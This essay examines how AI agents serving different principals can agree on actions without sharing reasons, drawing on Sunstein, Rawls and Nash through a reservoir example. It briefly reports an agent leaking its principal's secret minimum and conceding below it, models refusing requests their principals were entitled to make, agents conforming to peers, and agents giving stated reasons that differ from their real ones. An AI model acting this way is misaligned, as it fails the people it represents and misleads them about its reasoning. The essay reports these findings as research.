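# Agreement on Actions without Agreement on Reasons among AI Agents with Different Values

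## What it means to agree on an action but not on the reasons

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Committee members may pass a budget for different reasons, and judges on a court may reach the same verdict by different arguments. Political philosophers, legal scholars and economists have studied such agreements for decades. These agreements can now arise among AI programs too, because people with different aims have begun to use programs to deal with others on their behalf.

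Suppose a city draws its drinking water from a reservoir, a farm cooperative irrigates from it in summer, and a conservation trust looks after the fish that spawn in the river gravel below the dam. Each has an AI agent to represent its interests, and every month the agents exchange messages and vote on how much water to release. In March all three vote to hold water back. The city's agent wants enough drinking water for a dry summer, the cooperative's wants water for irrigation in July, and the trust's wants to avoid a surge that would wash the eggs out of the gravel. They can agree to hold the water back without settling whether fish matter more than wheat.

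This is a shallow agreement: agreement on what to do without agreement on why. (The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "incompletely theorized agreement" covers much the same ground among people who disagree on fundamental principle.)

### Agents and principals

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a system that repeatedly takes in its surroundings, works out what to do, acts and observes the result, until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. A language model agent works out what to do using a language model, the kind of program that produces a chatbot's replies. The cooperative's agent might read the water gauge and the other agents' messages, draft a proposal, send it, vote, and check the gauge again in April. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems already in use, requires an agent to do most of its tasks alone and turn to its principal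 only for critical decisions.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The city, the cooperative and the trust are separate principals. If one company owned every agent in a dispute, it could simply decide the outcome. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, a proposed set of rules for communication between agents, point out that independent principals have no such fallback. They have to reach agreement themselves, follow a policy they settled in advance, or go to an arbiter they all accept. Their examples are three family members' agents planning one holiday and two legal teams' agents drafting one contract.

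Parts of this already exist. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products on the market that deal with outsiders for a user, including Google's "Ask for Me", which phones shops about prices, and Pine AI, Li's own company, which disputes bills. Those agents mostly talk to people. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, also covers Claude negotiating against another AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that acts for someone else.

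A joint decision is one action or rule that several agents adopt together. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the general situation, in which several decision-makers interact to produce a single outcome. But its formal definition includes a principal agent that assigns the subtasks and combines the answers, for example by a vote, and there is no such agent at the reservoir.

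An agent may also agree to something its principal would not. In an example from Li and Shi, a woman selling a car for $15,000 tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The agent reveals it when the buyer asks, then accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave. Li and Shi tested thirteen models on similar situations. Nine failed their principal in less than a fifth of trials, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing requests the principal was entitled to make.

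### Values, beliefs and reasons

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, says that values concern what is good or bad and what we ought to promote. An agent's values are the standards by which it ranks outcomes. For example, it might rank the survival of fish eggs above income from electricity. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, such as that April will be dry. These words should be read modestly when applied to programs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves as a belief would, and make no claim about experience. "Value" and "want" can be read the same way.

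A reason combines the beliefs and values that an agent would cite to justify an action. The city's agent votes to hold water back because it believes the summer will be dry and values keeping the taps running. Neither the belief nor the value alone would lead it to vote that way.

A vote is therefore weak evidence of the reason behind it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that preferences are a poor substitute for them. Gabriel reports a related difficulty from machine learning, where any observed behaviour is the best choice under a large set of different goals. Three votes to hold water back could come from a love of fish, a fear of drought or many other motives.

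Asking the agent for its reasons helps only partly, since the reasons it states may differ from those it acts on. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities on an abstract values questionnaire with their priorities in concrete dilemmas, and found that many priorities changed rank. An agent that ranks wildlife above revenue on a questionnaire may rank revenue higher when it faces a specific decision.

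### How a group of agents comes to differ

Value-diverse agents are agents that rank outcomes differently, most obviously because they serve different principals. Their underlying models can also differ in values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 requests that each forced a trade-off between two values. One user, for example, wanted a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to cloud computing would definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. In over 70,000 cases, the answers diverged widely across most of the models. Anthropic's models leaned towards ethical responsibility, Google's towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's towards efficiency. The researchers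 designed the requests to provoke conflict, so the proportion doesn't show how often models disagree on ordinary work. Still, if the city and the cooperative gave identical instructions to agents from two different companies, the agents might weigh a hard case differently.

Instructions are the third source. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it a persona and instructions on top of its training, so three copies of one model could represent the three principals at the reservoir. The evidence suggests that such a role shows less about an agent's values than a trained disposition does.

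Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, prompted twelve models to be agreeable, and the models described themselves as much more agreeable on a questionnaire. The researchers then gave them moral dilemmas twice, adding a user's contrary opinion the second time, and counted how often the models changed their answers to match the user's. Agreeable people tend to do this more, but the agreeable persona had little or no consistent effect on how often the models did.

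Even in humans, a broad trait like agreeableness predicts particular acts badly, so some of the same researchers asked models narrower questions about what they intended to do in a given task. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that within one conversation, the models' stated intentions matched their behaviour about as well as people's do, with a correlation of 0.40 when they excluded a test of implicit bias. When the question and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation held only for behaviour anchored in something outside the prompt, such as biases from training, and collapsed for giving way to the user. Personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

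Trained dispositions are harder to override than instructed ones. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave models eleven different characters, some by standing instructions and some by training, and then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The instructed characters often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. The trained ones held up best on average, though all three models were small. Wu and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on about 340 short reactions written from a single belief about the self, such as being incapable. When they changed the role in the prompt, 44 to 88% of the effect remained. The training also affected behavior it had not covered. Models with the "incapable" training said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models with the opposite training, on factual questions that both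 could answer.

The same study contains the best evidence on the other side. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt without any training, the effects on behaviour reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. A prompted role can therefore affect what an agent does, and an agent instructed to speak for the fish may well vote for the fish all year. It is less certain that it would vote the same way in a new conversation, under contrary instructions, or on a matter its prompt never mentioned, which are the circumstances that strain an agreement.

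### Four ways to reach the same verdict

Suppose an engineer reports in March that the dam's main gate is cracked and might jam open. All three agents vote to hold the water back, and all three cite the danger to people living downstream. They share both the belief that using the gate is dangerous and the value of keeping those people safe, so they agree for the same reason.

In the original story, the agents have different reasons, but all of them can be true at once. The city's agent can accept that farmers need irrigation and that eggs need calm water without changing its own vote.

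Agents can also agree on an action for opposing reasons. Suppose the cooperative's agent expects a dry spring and the trust's agent expects a wet one. The cooperative's agent votes to hold water back because it expects little more to arrive before July. The trust's agent votes the same way because it expects rain to raise the river, and releasing more water on top of that would scour the gravel. If they swapped forecasts, both would vote to release water, the cooperative's agent to make room for the flood and spare the riverside fields, and the trust's agent to keep the gravel covered. So whichever forecast is correct, one of them has voted against its own aims. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

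Finally, an agent may have no reason except that others said it. The trust's agent has no instructions about March, reads two messages in favour of holding back, and adds a third. If someone asks why, it may well give a fluent explanation about fish, even though that was not its reason. This is conformity, which experimenters detect by comparing the answer a model gives alone with the one it gives after seeing answers from other people or models. If the trust's agent had grounds to think that the city's agent had better weather data, the city's vote would be evidence, and therefore a reason to hold back. Following it would then be sensible deference rather than conformity.

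The vote is three to zero in each of these cases. Real votes will also mix them, with two agents sharing a reason and the third going along.

All of this assumes that the agents agreed on an action, not just on a phrase. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on words like "fairness" and "transparency" but differed over what the words meant and how to apply them. Gabriel thinks it is good for parties to accept a principle for different reasons, but a problem if they mean different things by it. If the three agents had voted for "responsible water management", they would have had no specific action to carry out.

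### Three tests of stability

An agreement is stable to the extent that it survives changes in the circumstances that produced it. Gabriel, following the political philosopher John Rawls, asks whether people still endorse a principle after seeing it in practice. For the reservoir, we should distinguish three kinds of change.

The first is a change in power. The city builds a pipeline to a lake in the next valley and can now get through most summers without the reservoir. The other two still need the city, which pays for most of the dam's upkeep. Its agent could demand a large release every March, to sell the electricity, and threaten to stop paying if the others refuse. Will it go on voting to hold water back when it no longer has to? (The pipeline also weakens the city's own reason for storing water. In practice the two effects will be hard to separate.)

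New information, by contrast, can end the agreement even when all three agents believe it. If a forecast predicts heavy April rain, the agents of the city and the cooperative will expect the reservoir to refill by itself, so they can accept a release in March. The trust's agent will have more reason than before to oppose one, and the unanimous vote becomes two against one. With the cracked gate, all three agents had the same reason to hold water back. If a second inspection found the gate sound, all three would lose that reason at once, and any new split would have to come from their other aims.

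The agents may also face a case nobody foresaw. Suppose a disease breaks out among the fish and spreads fastest in slow water. Every agent had considered rain in March, so the forecast only changed the odds, but disease had not come up. Their agreement to hold water back does not settle whether to flush the river now. Agents with a common purpose could ask what it requires, but these three have only a record of how they voted, and each would apply it to the new case differently.

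An agreement can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the city's agent has firm orders to keep a reserve for its neighbours, the agreement reached in the March vote might well outlast the pipeline but still break down over the forecast.

One view is that agents with different values can rely on an agreement about the action alone. Each agent supports the action for its own reasons, so the agreement doesn't require anyone to win an argument and doesn't collapse if a single premise fails. Gabriel gives the example of human rights, which some people support because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because they see a proven way to limit harm. The opposing view is that an agent's reasons determine what it does next, so agents that agree only on the action will stop agreeing when the situation changes. On this view, a lasting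 agreement has to cover at least some of the reasons. The April forecast is a small example of this.

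## The case for leaving the theory open

The fullest defence of relying on shallow agreement comes from law, where people who disagree deeply often have to decide things together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that people in a well-functioning legal system try to agree on the result of a case and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. They don't need to agree on fundamental principle, and they offer no more theory than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this habit helps to keep a diverse society stable and is a way for people to show each other respect.

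In a completely theorized agreement, the parties would share a general theory and every step from it to the conclusion. Few people work out that much alone, let alone in a group. Nearly every agreement leaves something open, and which part it leaves open matters a good deal.

### Where an agreement can stop

In 1977 a small Nazi party planned a march in Skokie, a suburb of Chicago where many survivors of the Holocaust lived, and the town went to court to stop it. Two judges might agree only on a particular result, that the march must go ahead. Or they might also agree on a low-level principle, that a government can restrict speech only when the speech poses a clear and present danger, a test the US Supreme Court first stated in 1919. This principle explains the result and would decide some other cases, but it leaves open why speech deserves protection. One judge may accept it because open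 debate leads to better government, and the other because people have a right to speak their minds.

Or the judges may share only an abstract commitment to freedom of speech and still disagree about whether it covers the march. Agreements on abstractions are common outside courts too. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree bitterly about whether abortion is murder.

The 1995 article is mostly about results and the low-level principles that go with them. In a 2007 paper, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein gave abstractions much more room, because constitutions depend on them. Drafters who could never agree on a list of cases can agree to protect equality under the law and leave judges to work out what it requires. So people can get away from a disagreement in either direction. Drafters avoid a dispute about cases by moving up to an abstraction,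 and judges avoid a dispute about theory by moving down to the case. (Rawls's overlapping consensus is an agreement on principles of justice, which puts it nearer the abstract end.)

The March vote at the reservoir settled one decision without stating a principle, so it is a shallower agreement than those Sunstein mainly has in mind. Suppose the three agents had instead adopted a rule against releasing water above a fixed flow until the eggs hatch. Each could accept this low-level principle for the same reason it voted as it did in March, and they could also apply it in the first week of April without another vote.

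### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The most famous example of agreement without shared reasons is an agreement on a list of abstract rights. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, asked philosophers, scientists and political figures around the world what human rights are based on. In his introduction to the published replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions. Someone there was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why."

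People often retell this as a story about the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Maritain told it second-hand about a different body, and the UN commission that wrote the Declaration made little use of UNESCO's survey. But the delegates who finished the text did much the same. In an early draft of Article 1, nature endowed human beings with reason and conscience, and Brazil's delegation wanted to add that God had created them in his image. The delegates left out both nature and God. In December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

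The Declaration is still in use, so in one sense the agreement has lasted. It was also easy to reach, since the Declaration was not legally binding. When governments tried to turn it into binding treaties, they disagreed over whether a right to work or to housing was the same kind of right as a right to a fair trial, and in 1966 they adopted two separate treaties. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. The delegates of 1948 had avoided the question of why people have rights, but it came up again when their successors had to decide which rights to enforce.

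### Disagreement lasts, and decisions cannot wait

Sunstein's argument starts with judges, who have to decide free speech cases even when they disagree about the purpose of free speech. They rarely change each other's minds, however long they sit on the same court, and most lack the time and philosophical skill to work out a full theory. If courts had to settle the theory first, they would leave many cases undecided, and a judge who rushed the theory would probably get it wrong.

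All of this assumes that the disagreement is intractable. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy, but they point out that the parties may be wrong to think their disagreement is intractable. Two groups who settle early on policy X might both have come to prefer policy Y if they had kept talking. They also admit that anyone who recommends such an agreement has already judged the matter urgent and the dispute intractable, and that others can contest both judgements.

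Sunstein's partial answer is that a narrow ruling decides one case and leaves scholars, legislators and voters free to continue the argument. But they may have less incentive to do so once the practical question is settled.

### Particulars are easier to agree on than theories

The best evidence for this premise comes from the National Commission that Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Two years earlier, Americans had learned that government doctors had left hundreds of black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. The Commission's eleven members included scientists, lawyers and ethicists of different faiths and none. Albert Jonsen was one of them, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the Commission as a consultant.

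In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin report that the commissioners mostly agreed on what to recommend, even on subjects as difficult as research on children. They understood each other well enough to know what they were agreeing to, but they could not agree on the reasons for it. They saw particular kinds of research in much the same way, but disagreed when they discussed general principles. They made progress by starting from a case that everyone found clear and asking how a harder case differed from it.

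Jonsen and Toulmin took part in the events they describe and were writing a book in defence of this way of reasoning. The Commission did agree on some principles. Congress had told it to identify them, and its Belmont Report of 1979 names respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which are broad enough for people with rival moral theories to share. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted much of that report, thinks that principles guided the commissioners more than Jonsen and Toulmin allow.

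The method did not always work, because moving to particulars gets people past a theoretical disagreement only if their judgment of the particular case doesn't depend on it. In 1975 one commissioner, the law professor David Louisell, dissented from recommendations to allow some research on fetuses that were about to be aborted and could not benefit from it. He held that the coming abortion did not weaken a fetus's claim to protection. A more detailed description of the research would not have helped, because the dispute was about what researchers owe to a fetus that is about to die.

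The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that this happens to judges more often than Sunstein allowed. In *In Praise of Theory* (1997), he discusses people harmed by a drug that many companies made, who cannot prove which company's product harmed them. A lawyer who argues that each company should pay in proportion to its market share is claiming that some principle justifies the earlier decisions and extends to this one. The companies' lawyer can answer that the principle contradicts the rest of accident law, which makes people pay only for harm they caused. To decide between them, the judge has to ask what accident law is for, and perhaps then what makes it fair to hold anyone responsible. Dworkin called this move to more general questions "justificatory ascent". Most cases don't require it, but a judge cannot know in advance which ones will, and a judge who refuses it after a fair challenge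 can no longer justify the decision.

Sunstein replies that judges can agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory it presupposes. There may well be a theory that would justify the ruling on the drug companies, and several different theories might, but the judges can reach the ruling without naming one. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with unlimited time and skill, but real judges make mistakes when they theorize, and they need their colleagues' votes.

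Dworkin accepts that judges can usually rely on low-level principles, and Sunstein accepts that they sometimes need more general ones. They disagree about what judges should do in doubtful cases. Dworkin's point seems hard to avoid there, because if one side shows that two accepted low-level principles conflict, another low-level principle may not be enough to decide between them.

### Silence shows respect and limits what losers lose

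Suppose the court in the Skokie case had announced that an individual's freedom of expression always matters more than a community's grief. The survivors would have lost the case and also heard a court reject their view of what neighbours owe each other. After a narrow ruling, they "lose a decision, but not the world", in Sunstein's phrase, and they may win the next one. This gives them more reason to keep accepting the court's authority. The judges have also shown them some respect by not attacking their deepest commitments when the case did not require it.

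But silence about theory also leaves existing arrangements in place, and the people harmed by those arrangements may need a theory to explain what is wrong with the arrangements. The history of school segregation in the United States gives some support to both sides. In 1950 the Supreme Court ordered the University of Texas to admit a black student to its law school because the state's separate law school for black students was inferior. The justices declined to decide whether segregation was itself unlawful. Their ruling helped that student and prepared the way for *Brown v. Board of Education*, which rejected segregated public schools in 1954. But while the Court left that question open, millions of children stayed in segregated schools.

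Sunstein denies that narrow reasoning always favours the existing order, because comparisons can change the law a great deal. Once courts had condemned discrimination by race, lawyers could argue that discrimination by sex was relevantly similar, and they won important cases that way without a complete theory of equality. This shows that reform is possible under narrow agreements, but it gives little indication of how long the people who need reform will wait.

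The claim about respect is also open to doubt, because some people on the losing side would prefer a full explanation they reject to a tactful silence.

### Narrow agreements are easier to revise

*Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (Sunstein 1996), the book that grew out of this work, argues that courts best help people live together by resolving particular cases without taking sides in more abstract conflicts. One advantage is that later judges have room to learn. A court that wrote down a complete theory of equality in 1950 would have included the prejudices of the time. Because courts did not do that, later judges could ask whether sex, age or disability resembled race in the ways that mattered, and change their answers as the facts and their own views changed.

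The legal theorist Larry Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, argues that the reasoning by analogy this depends on is "a fantasy". Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge needs a principle to decide which ones matter. If the principle is sound, the judge can apply it directly to the new case, and the old case adds nothing. If the judge follows it only because an earlier court laid it down, the judge is obeying a rule rather than reasoning by analogy. Alexander adds that such reasoning, if it existed, would be a bad way to decide cases, because a judge who had to find a principle that fit every past decision would have to fit the mistaken ones too.

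In the reservoir case, suppose that by May the eggs have hatched but the young fish are still in the gravel. The trust's agent will say that May is like March because the fish are still vulnerable. The cooperative's agent will say that whether May is like March depends on how much water is left for July. The record of a unanimous vote in March can't show which of them is right.

Sunstein answers that people who reason by analogy do use principles, but low-level ones that they work out while comparing the cases. A judge who thinks the Skokie march resembles an earlier protest can say that neither posed a clear and present danger. That is a good answer for agreements that include such a principle, and researchers in AI and law have since built formal models of how past decisions can constrain new ones without a shared theory. But Sunstein's answer doesn't help when the parties agree only on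 a result.

This premise is also in tension with the hope for stability, because the parties can rely less on an agreement that is easy to revise. When one party wants to revise it, the others may most want to rely on it.

### When Sunstein would go deeper

Sunstein accepted that judges sometimes need theory. Some cases can't be decided without a fair amount of it. Low-level principles can conflict, and then someone has to ask which should give way. After many years of seeing many cases in one area, judges may also be confident enough to adopt a more general account of it.

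Sunstein also concedes, more damagingly, that an incompletely theorized agreement can be unjust, and that there is then little reason to keep it stable. People may agree because they share a prejudice, or because they left out someone who would have objected. But seeing that an agreement is unjust requires a standard of justice from outside it. Sunstein's defence of silence therefore applies only to particular people on particular occasions, and it assumes that others are still arguing about justice elsewhere.

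Sunstein gives that job mainly to democratic politics. The case for judicial modesty is partly that American federal judges are unelected, hold office for life and have no special training in moral philosophy. Voters and legislators are in a different position, and some of the largest changes in American law, such as the abolition of slavery, came from people who openly fought for a principle.

### A proposal for AI policy

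Stix and Maas applied the idea outside the courts, to AI policy. In 2021, researchers in that field seemed to fall into two loose camps. One worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other about what much more powerful systems might do later. Stix and Maas suspected that people exaggerated the gap, but argued that the camps could work together even if it was real. The camps could set aside their theoretical dispute when it looked intractable and they shared an urgent practical problem.

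They suggested four areas, the first being norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. One camp might worry about criminals and disinformation, and the other about the eventual open release of very advanced systems, but both could want researchers to take more care. The second area was military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years. The third and fourth were protecting public debate from AI-generated disinformation and protecting citizens from technology that secretly steers their behaviour. On the last, someone worried about surveillance by companies could join someone worried that a future government might use AI to make its own values permanent.

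Stix and Maas assumed that policymakers listen more to a united community, and cited three historical cases in support. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA and gained influence over the public debate. Scientists who opposed missile defences largely agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably missed a chance to shape policy. These three selected cases support the value of unity more than the value of leaving reasons open. The biologists at Asilomar, for instance, also shared a reason, the fear of accidentally creating new infectious organisms.

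A dispute in 2023 comes closer to a test. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow critics of large language models replied that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. They still rejected the letter, mainly because it justified those measures by the dangers of imagined future minds and passed over harms that companies were already causing. Since both camps wanted watermarks, a proposal for watermarks alone, without the letter's theory of why they were needed, might have won signatures from both.

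Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. People who skip the discussion of their differences may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down without warning when the technology changes. They regard such agreements as a stopgap and think that deeper debate is necessary in the long run. They also fear that parties will carelessly agree on a phrase like "responsible AI development" instead of a policy such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The parties would then have stopped arguing about principles without gaining a policy. To prevent this, Stix and Maas propose tying each agreement to a specific action.

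### From judges to AI agents

The premise that disagreement lasts probably applies more strongly to agents like the three at the reservoir than to judges. A judge can change sides after hearing a good argument, but the trust's agent has no authority to stop caring about fish, however good the cooperative's argument is, because that aim belongs to the trust. Even after a long debate, each agent would still have to vote according to its principal's priorities.

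Decisions also cannot wait, because the agents don't control when the river rises. But the argument from limited time was made for busy judges, and it needs a new defence for language model agents, which can exchange hundreds of messages in an afternoon. Stix and Maas call a dispute intractable if nobody is likely to resolve it soon, or if the parties lack the time and capacity to reason it through. The second kind has become much less common for AI agents.

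A better argument for brevity is that explanations can reveal private information, as when the agent in Li and Shi's car sale revealed its principal's minimum. If the cooperative's agent explains why it needs water in July, the others learn how much the cooperative would give up to get it. Explanations can also take up the principals' time, which is still scarce, because agents have to refer some questions back to them.

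The evidence that people agree more easily on particular cases than on theories may not apply to AI agents, and this would need to be tested. The eleven commissioners lived in the same country and had much the same idea of what hurts a child. Language models may even agree more easily on abstractions, since they have all been trained on the same praise of fairness and transparency. Models' priorities often shift between a values questionnaire and a concrete dilemma, so two agents could agree about values in general and still vote differently on whether to release water.

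The argument from mutual respect also needs a new defence. There is no good evidence that the trust's agent minds when others reject its theory of the value of fish, but the trust's members may mind very much. If the agents adopted a joint statement that wheat matters more than fish, the members would have to live under an arrangement in which their view had been formally rejected. Leaving the question open can show them respect, but only if they can see what their agents agreed to and what was left open. If no principal ever reads the record, the argument from respect is weak.

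The point about losers depends on whether the parties will meet again. The reservoir agents vote every month, so an agent that loses in March has another chance in April. Two agents that negotiate the sale of one car have no later negotiation in which the loser could do better.

The premise that rules can be revised is the hardest to preserve among AI agents. In a legal system, the losing side has a motive to appeal or to bring a better case later, and judges publish explanations that critics can attack. AI agents may apply a rule thousands of times before any person looks at the results, so they would need a substitute for the appeal, such as an expiry date for the rule or a right for any agent to call a new vote. The explanations agents give may also not match their real reasons. A low-level principle helps with this if anyone can check whether the agents follow it. The trust can read a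 gauge to see whether the city's agent is keeping to the flow limit, whatever that agent's motive.

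## Agreement from principle and agreement from the balance of power

A gauge can show that the city's agent has kept to the flow limit so far, but not whether it will continue to once the city has its pipeline and no longer needs the others. That depends on why the agent accepted the limit. Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement by the parties' reasons for accepting the terms. In a modus vivendi, each party keeps to the terms only while the balance of power makes that worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, each party keeps to them because it thinks they are right, judging from its own moral outlook.

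### Treaties and toleration

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Sensible negotiators write the terms so that neither state would gain by breaking them, and both states know this. But each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

Rawls's main example of a modus vivendi is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and repress heresy, so each would tolerate the other only until it became dominant. France followed roughly this pattern. In 1598 Henry IV ended decades of civil war with the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants worship in many places and keep garrisons in dozens of towns. The crown took away the garrisons in the 1620s, and in 1685 Louis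 XIV revoked the edict. But a modus vivendi can last long after the balance of power behind it has gone. French Protestants kept their right to worship for more than fifty years after losing the garrisons, though the crown gradually restricted it.

Rawls illustrates an overlapping consensus with three groups that support the same basic liberties. The first has a religious doctrine that itself calls for free faith. The second follows a moral philosophy like Kant's or Mill's. The third has no complete moral system, but thinks that the values of fair political cooperation normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. Each group would still support the liberties if it became the majority, because its reasons don't depend on its being weak. Rawls's test is whether support for the agreement survives a change in the distribution of power.

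He later called this "stability for the right reasons". Thrasher and Vallier (2013) explain in *The Fragility of Consensus* that a conception of justice has this stability when citizens comply from moral motives and not merely for accidental or pragmatic ones. A police state might last just as long, but it would depend on force.

Rawls asks for more than Sunstein does. One of Sunstein's judges may go along with a ruling just to get the case decided, but each of Rawls's citizens must accept the principles for their society's main institutions on moral grounds. They also need shared rules for weighing evidence, since otherwise they couldn't tell what the principles require in a given case. Their deepest reasons for accepting the principles can still differ.

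### Dividing ten units of water

To see what a change in power does, suppose the cooperative's agent and the trust's agent must divide 10 units of water, and each values every unit equally. If they fail to agree, the river authority gives each agent 2 units and lets the other 6 run to the sea. A party's fallback is what it gets without a deal.

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If the cooperative gets *x* units and has fallback *a*, and the trust gets 10 − *x* and has fallback *b*, the Nash bargaining solution maximises

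(*x* − *a*)(10 − *x* − *b*)

The maximum is at *x* = (10 + *a* − *b*)/2, which means each party gets its fallback and they split the rest evenly. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, and it treats the parties alike when their positions are alike. Its answer doesn't depend on the scale each party uses to measure value, or on whether options that nobody would have chosen are available.

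With fallbacks of 2 each, the solution is 5 and 5. Then a court upholds an old water right that guarantees the cooperative 6 units, with or without a deal. The fallbacks now add up to 8, so a deal adds only 2 units. The parties split those evenly, and the solution becomes 7 and 3.

| Cooperative and trust get | Product of gains with fallbacks 2 and 2 | Product of gains with fallbacks 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
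| 5 and 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | No deal: the cooperative would lose 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 8 and 2 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |

Neither side's views on fish or wheat have changed, but if the equal split was a modus vivendi, the cooperative's agent will now reopen it because it can get 6 units by walking away. The trust's agent will accept 3 because it would otherwise get 2.

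A smaller shift might not have changed the deal. If the ruling had guaranteed the cooperative only 4 units, the Nash solution would have moved to 6 units for the cooperative and 4 for the trust, so the cooperative's agent would have had a motive to ask for more. But if the trust's agent had refused to renegotiate, a threat to leave would not have been credible, because the cooperative would still have done better with 5 units than with the 4 it would get by leaving.

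Now suppose that both parties adopted the equal split on principle. The cooperative's members believe that God gave the river to everyone, the trust's members believe that rivers are common property, and both conclude that those who depend on a river should share it equally. After the ruling, the cooperative could take more, but its members still think it should take an equal share. Its agent therefore keeps to 5 units, which is 1 less than it could get by leaving and 2 less than by bargaining again. If the cooperative's fallback were 8, keeping to 5 would mean giving up 3 units compared with leaving, and a party that would give up 1 unit for its principle might not give up 3.

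The content of the principle also matters. If the cooperative's members believe that people should have whatever water the law entitles them to, the ruling gives them a principled reason to reopen the deal. An observer who saw only the demand for more water could not tell whether it came from principle or from power.

### Whether self-interest can hold an agreement together

Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that Rawls underrates self-interest. States that sign a treaty gain and lose power outside its terms, whereas parties in a democracy do so under the agreement's own rules, and they know this when they accept it. The losers of an election can wait for the next one, and the winners have reason not to abuse their power because enough citizens would resist. Citizens will defend other people's rights out of self-interest if they expect the same protection in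 return.

The water example shows when this works. Suppose that a coin toss each year decides which of the two parties has the right to 6 units, while the other has a fallback of 2, and that anyone who breaks the equal split of 5 units each ends all cooperation for good. This year's winner would gain 1 unit by breaking the split, but would then average 4 units a year instead of 5. It would expect to break even after one more year and lose from then on, so a selfish agent that expects to be at the reservoir for years should keep to the equal split. If the cooperative holds the right permanently, it does better alone every year, so a selfish cooperative should leave.

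Basu's argument is therefore most convincing for shifts in power that the parties foresaw and that may reverse, and the city's pipeline meets neither condition. Basu also defines a self-enforcing democracy as one where every major group already has enough incentive to comply, so the argument shows that such agreements are possible, but not how common they are. The philosopher Gerald Gaus was more pessimistic about self-interest. He thought agents who follow rules only as a means to their own goals will defect while others cooperate, and that lasting cooperation needs agents who can follow a rule even when it frustrates their goals.

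Rawls thought that agreement from the balance of power could become agreement from principle. People may accept toleration reluctantly, to end a war, and then come to value it because it works. Most people's moral outlooks are loose enough to adjust if they later notice a conflict with toleration. Rawls suggests that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. But he expected this change to take generations. An AI agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of the last one can't go through it, although the members of the cooperative and the trust could.

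### Whether the reasons have to be shared

Rawls's successors disagree about how much the parties' reasons must have in common. They debate public justification, the idea that a law may coerce people only if it is justified to each of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, this means that each member of the public must have sufficient reason to endorse the law. The consensus view requires a reason they can all share, while the convergence view allows each person to have a different one. Similarly, if one person trades apples for another's bananas, both have good reason to trade, even if neither understands the other's taste in fruit.

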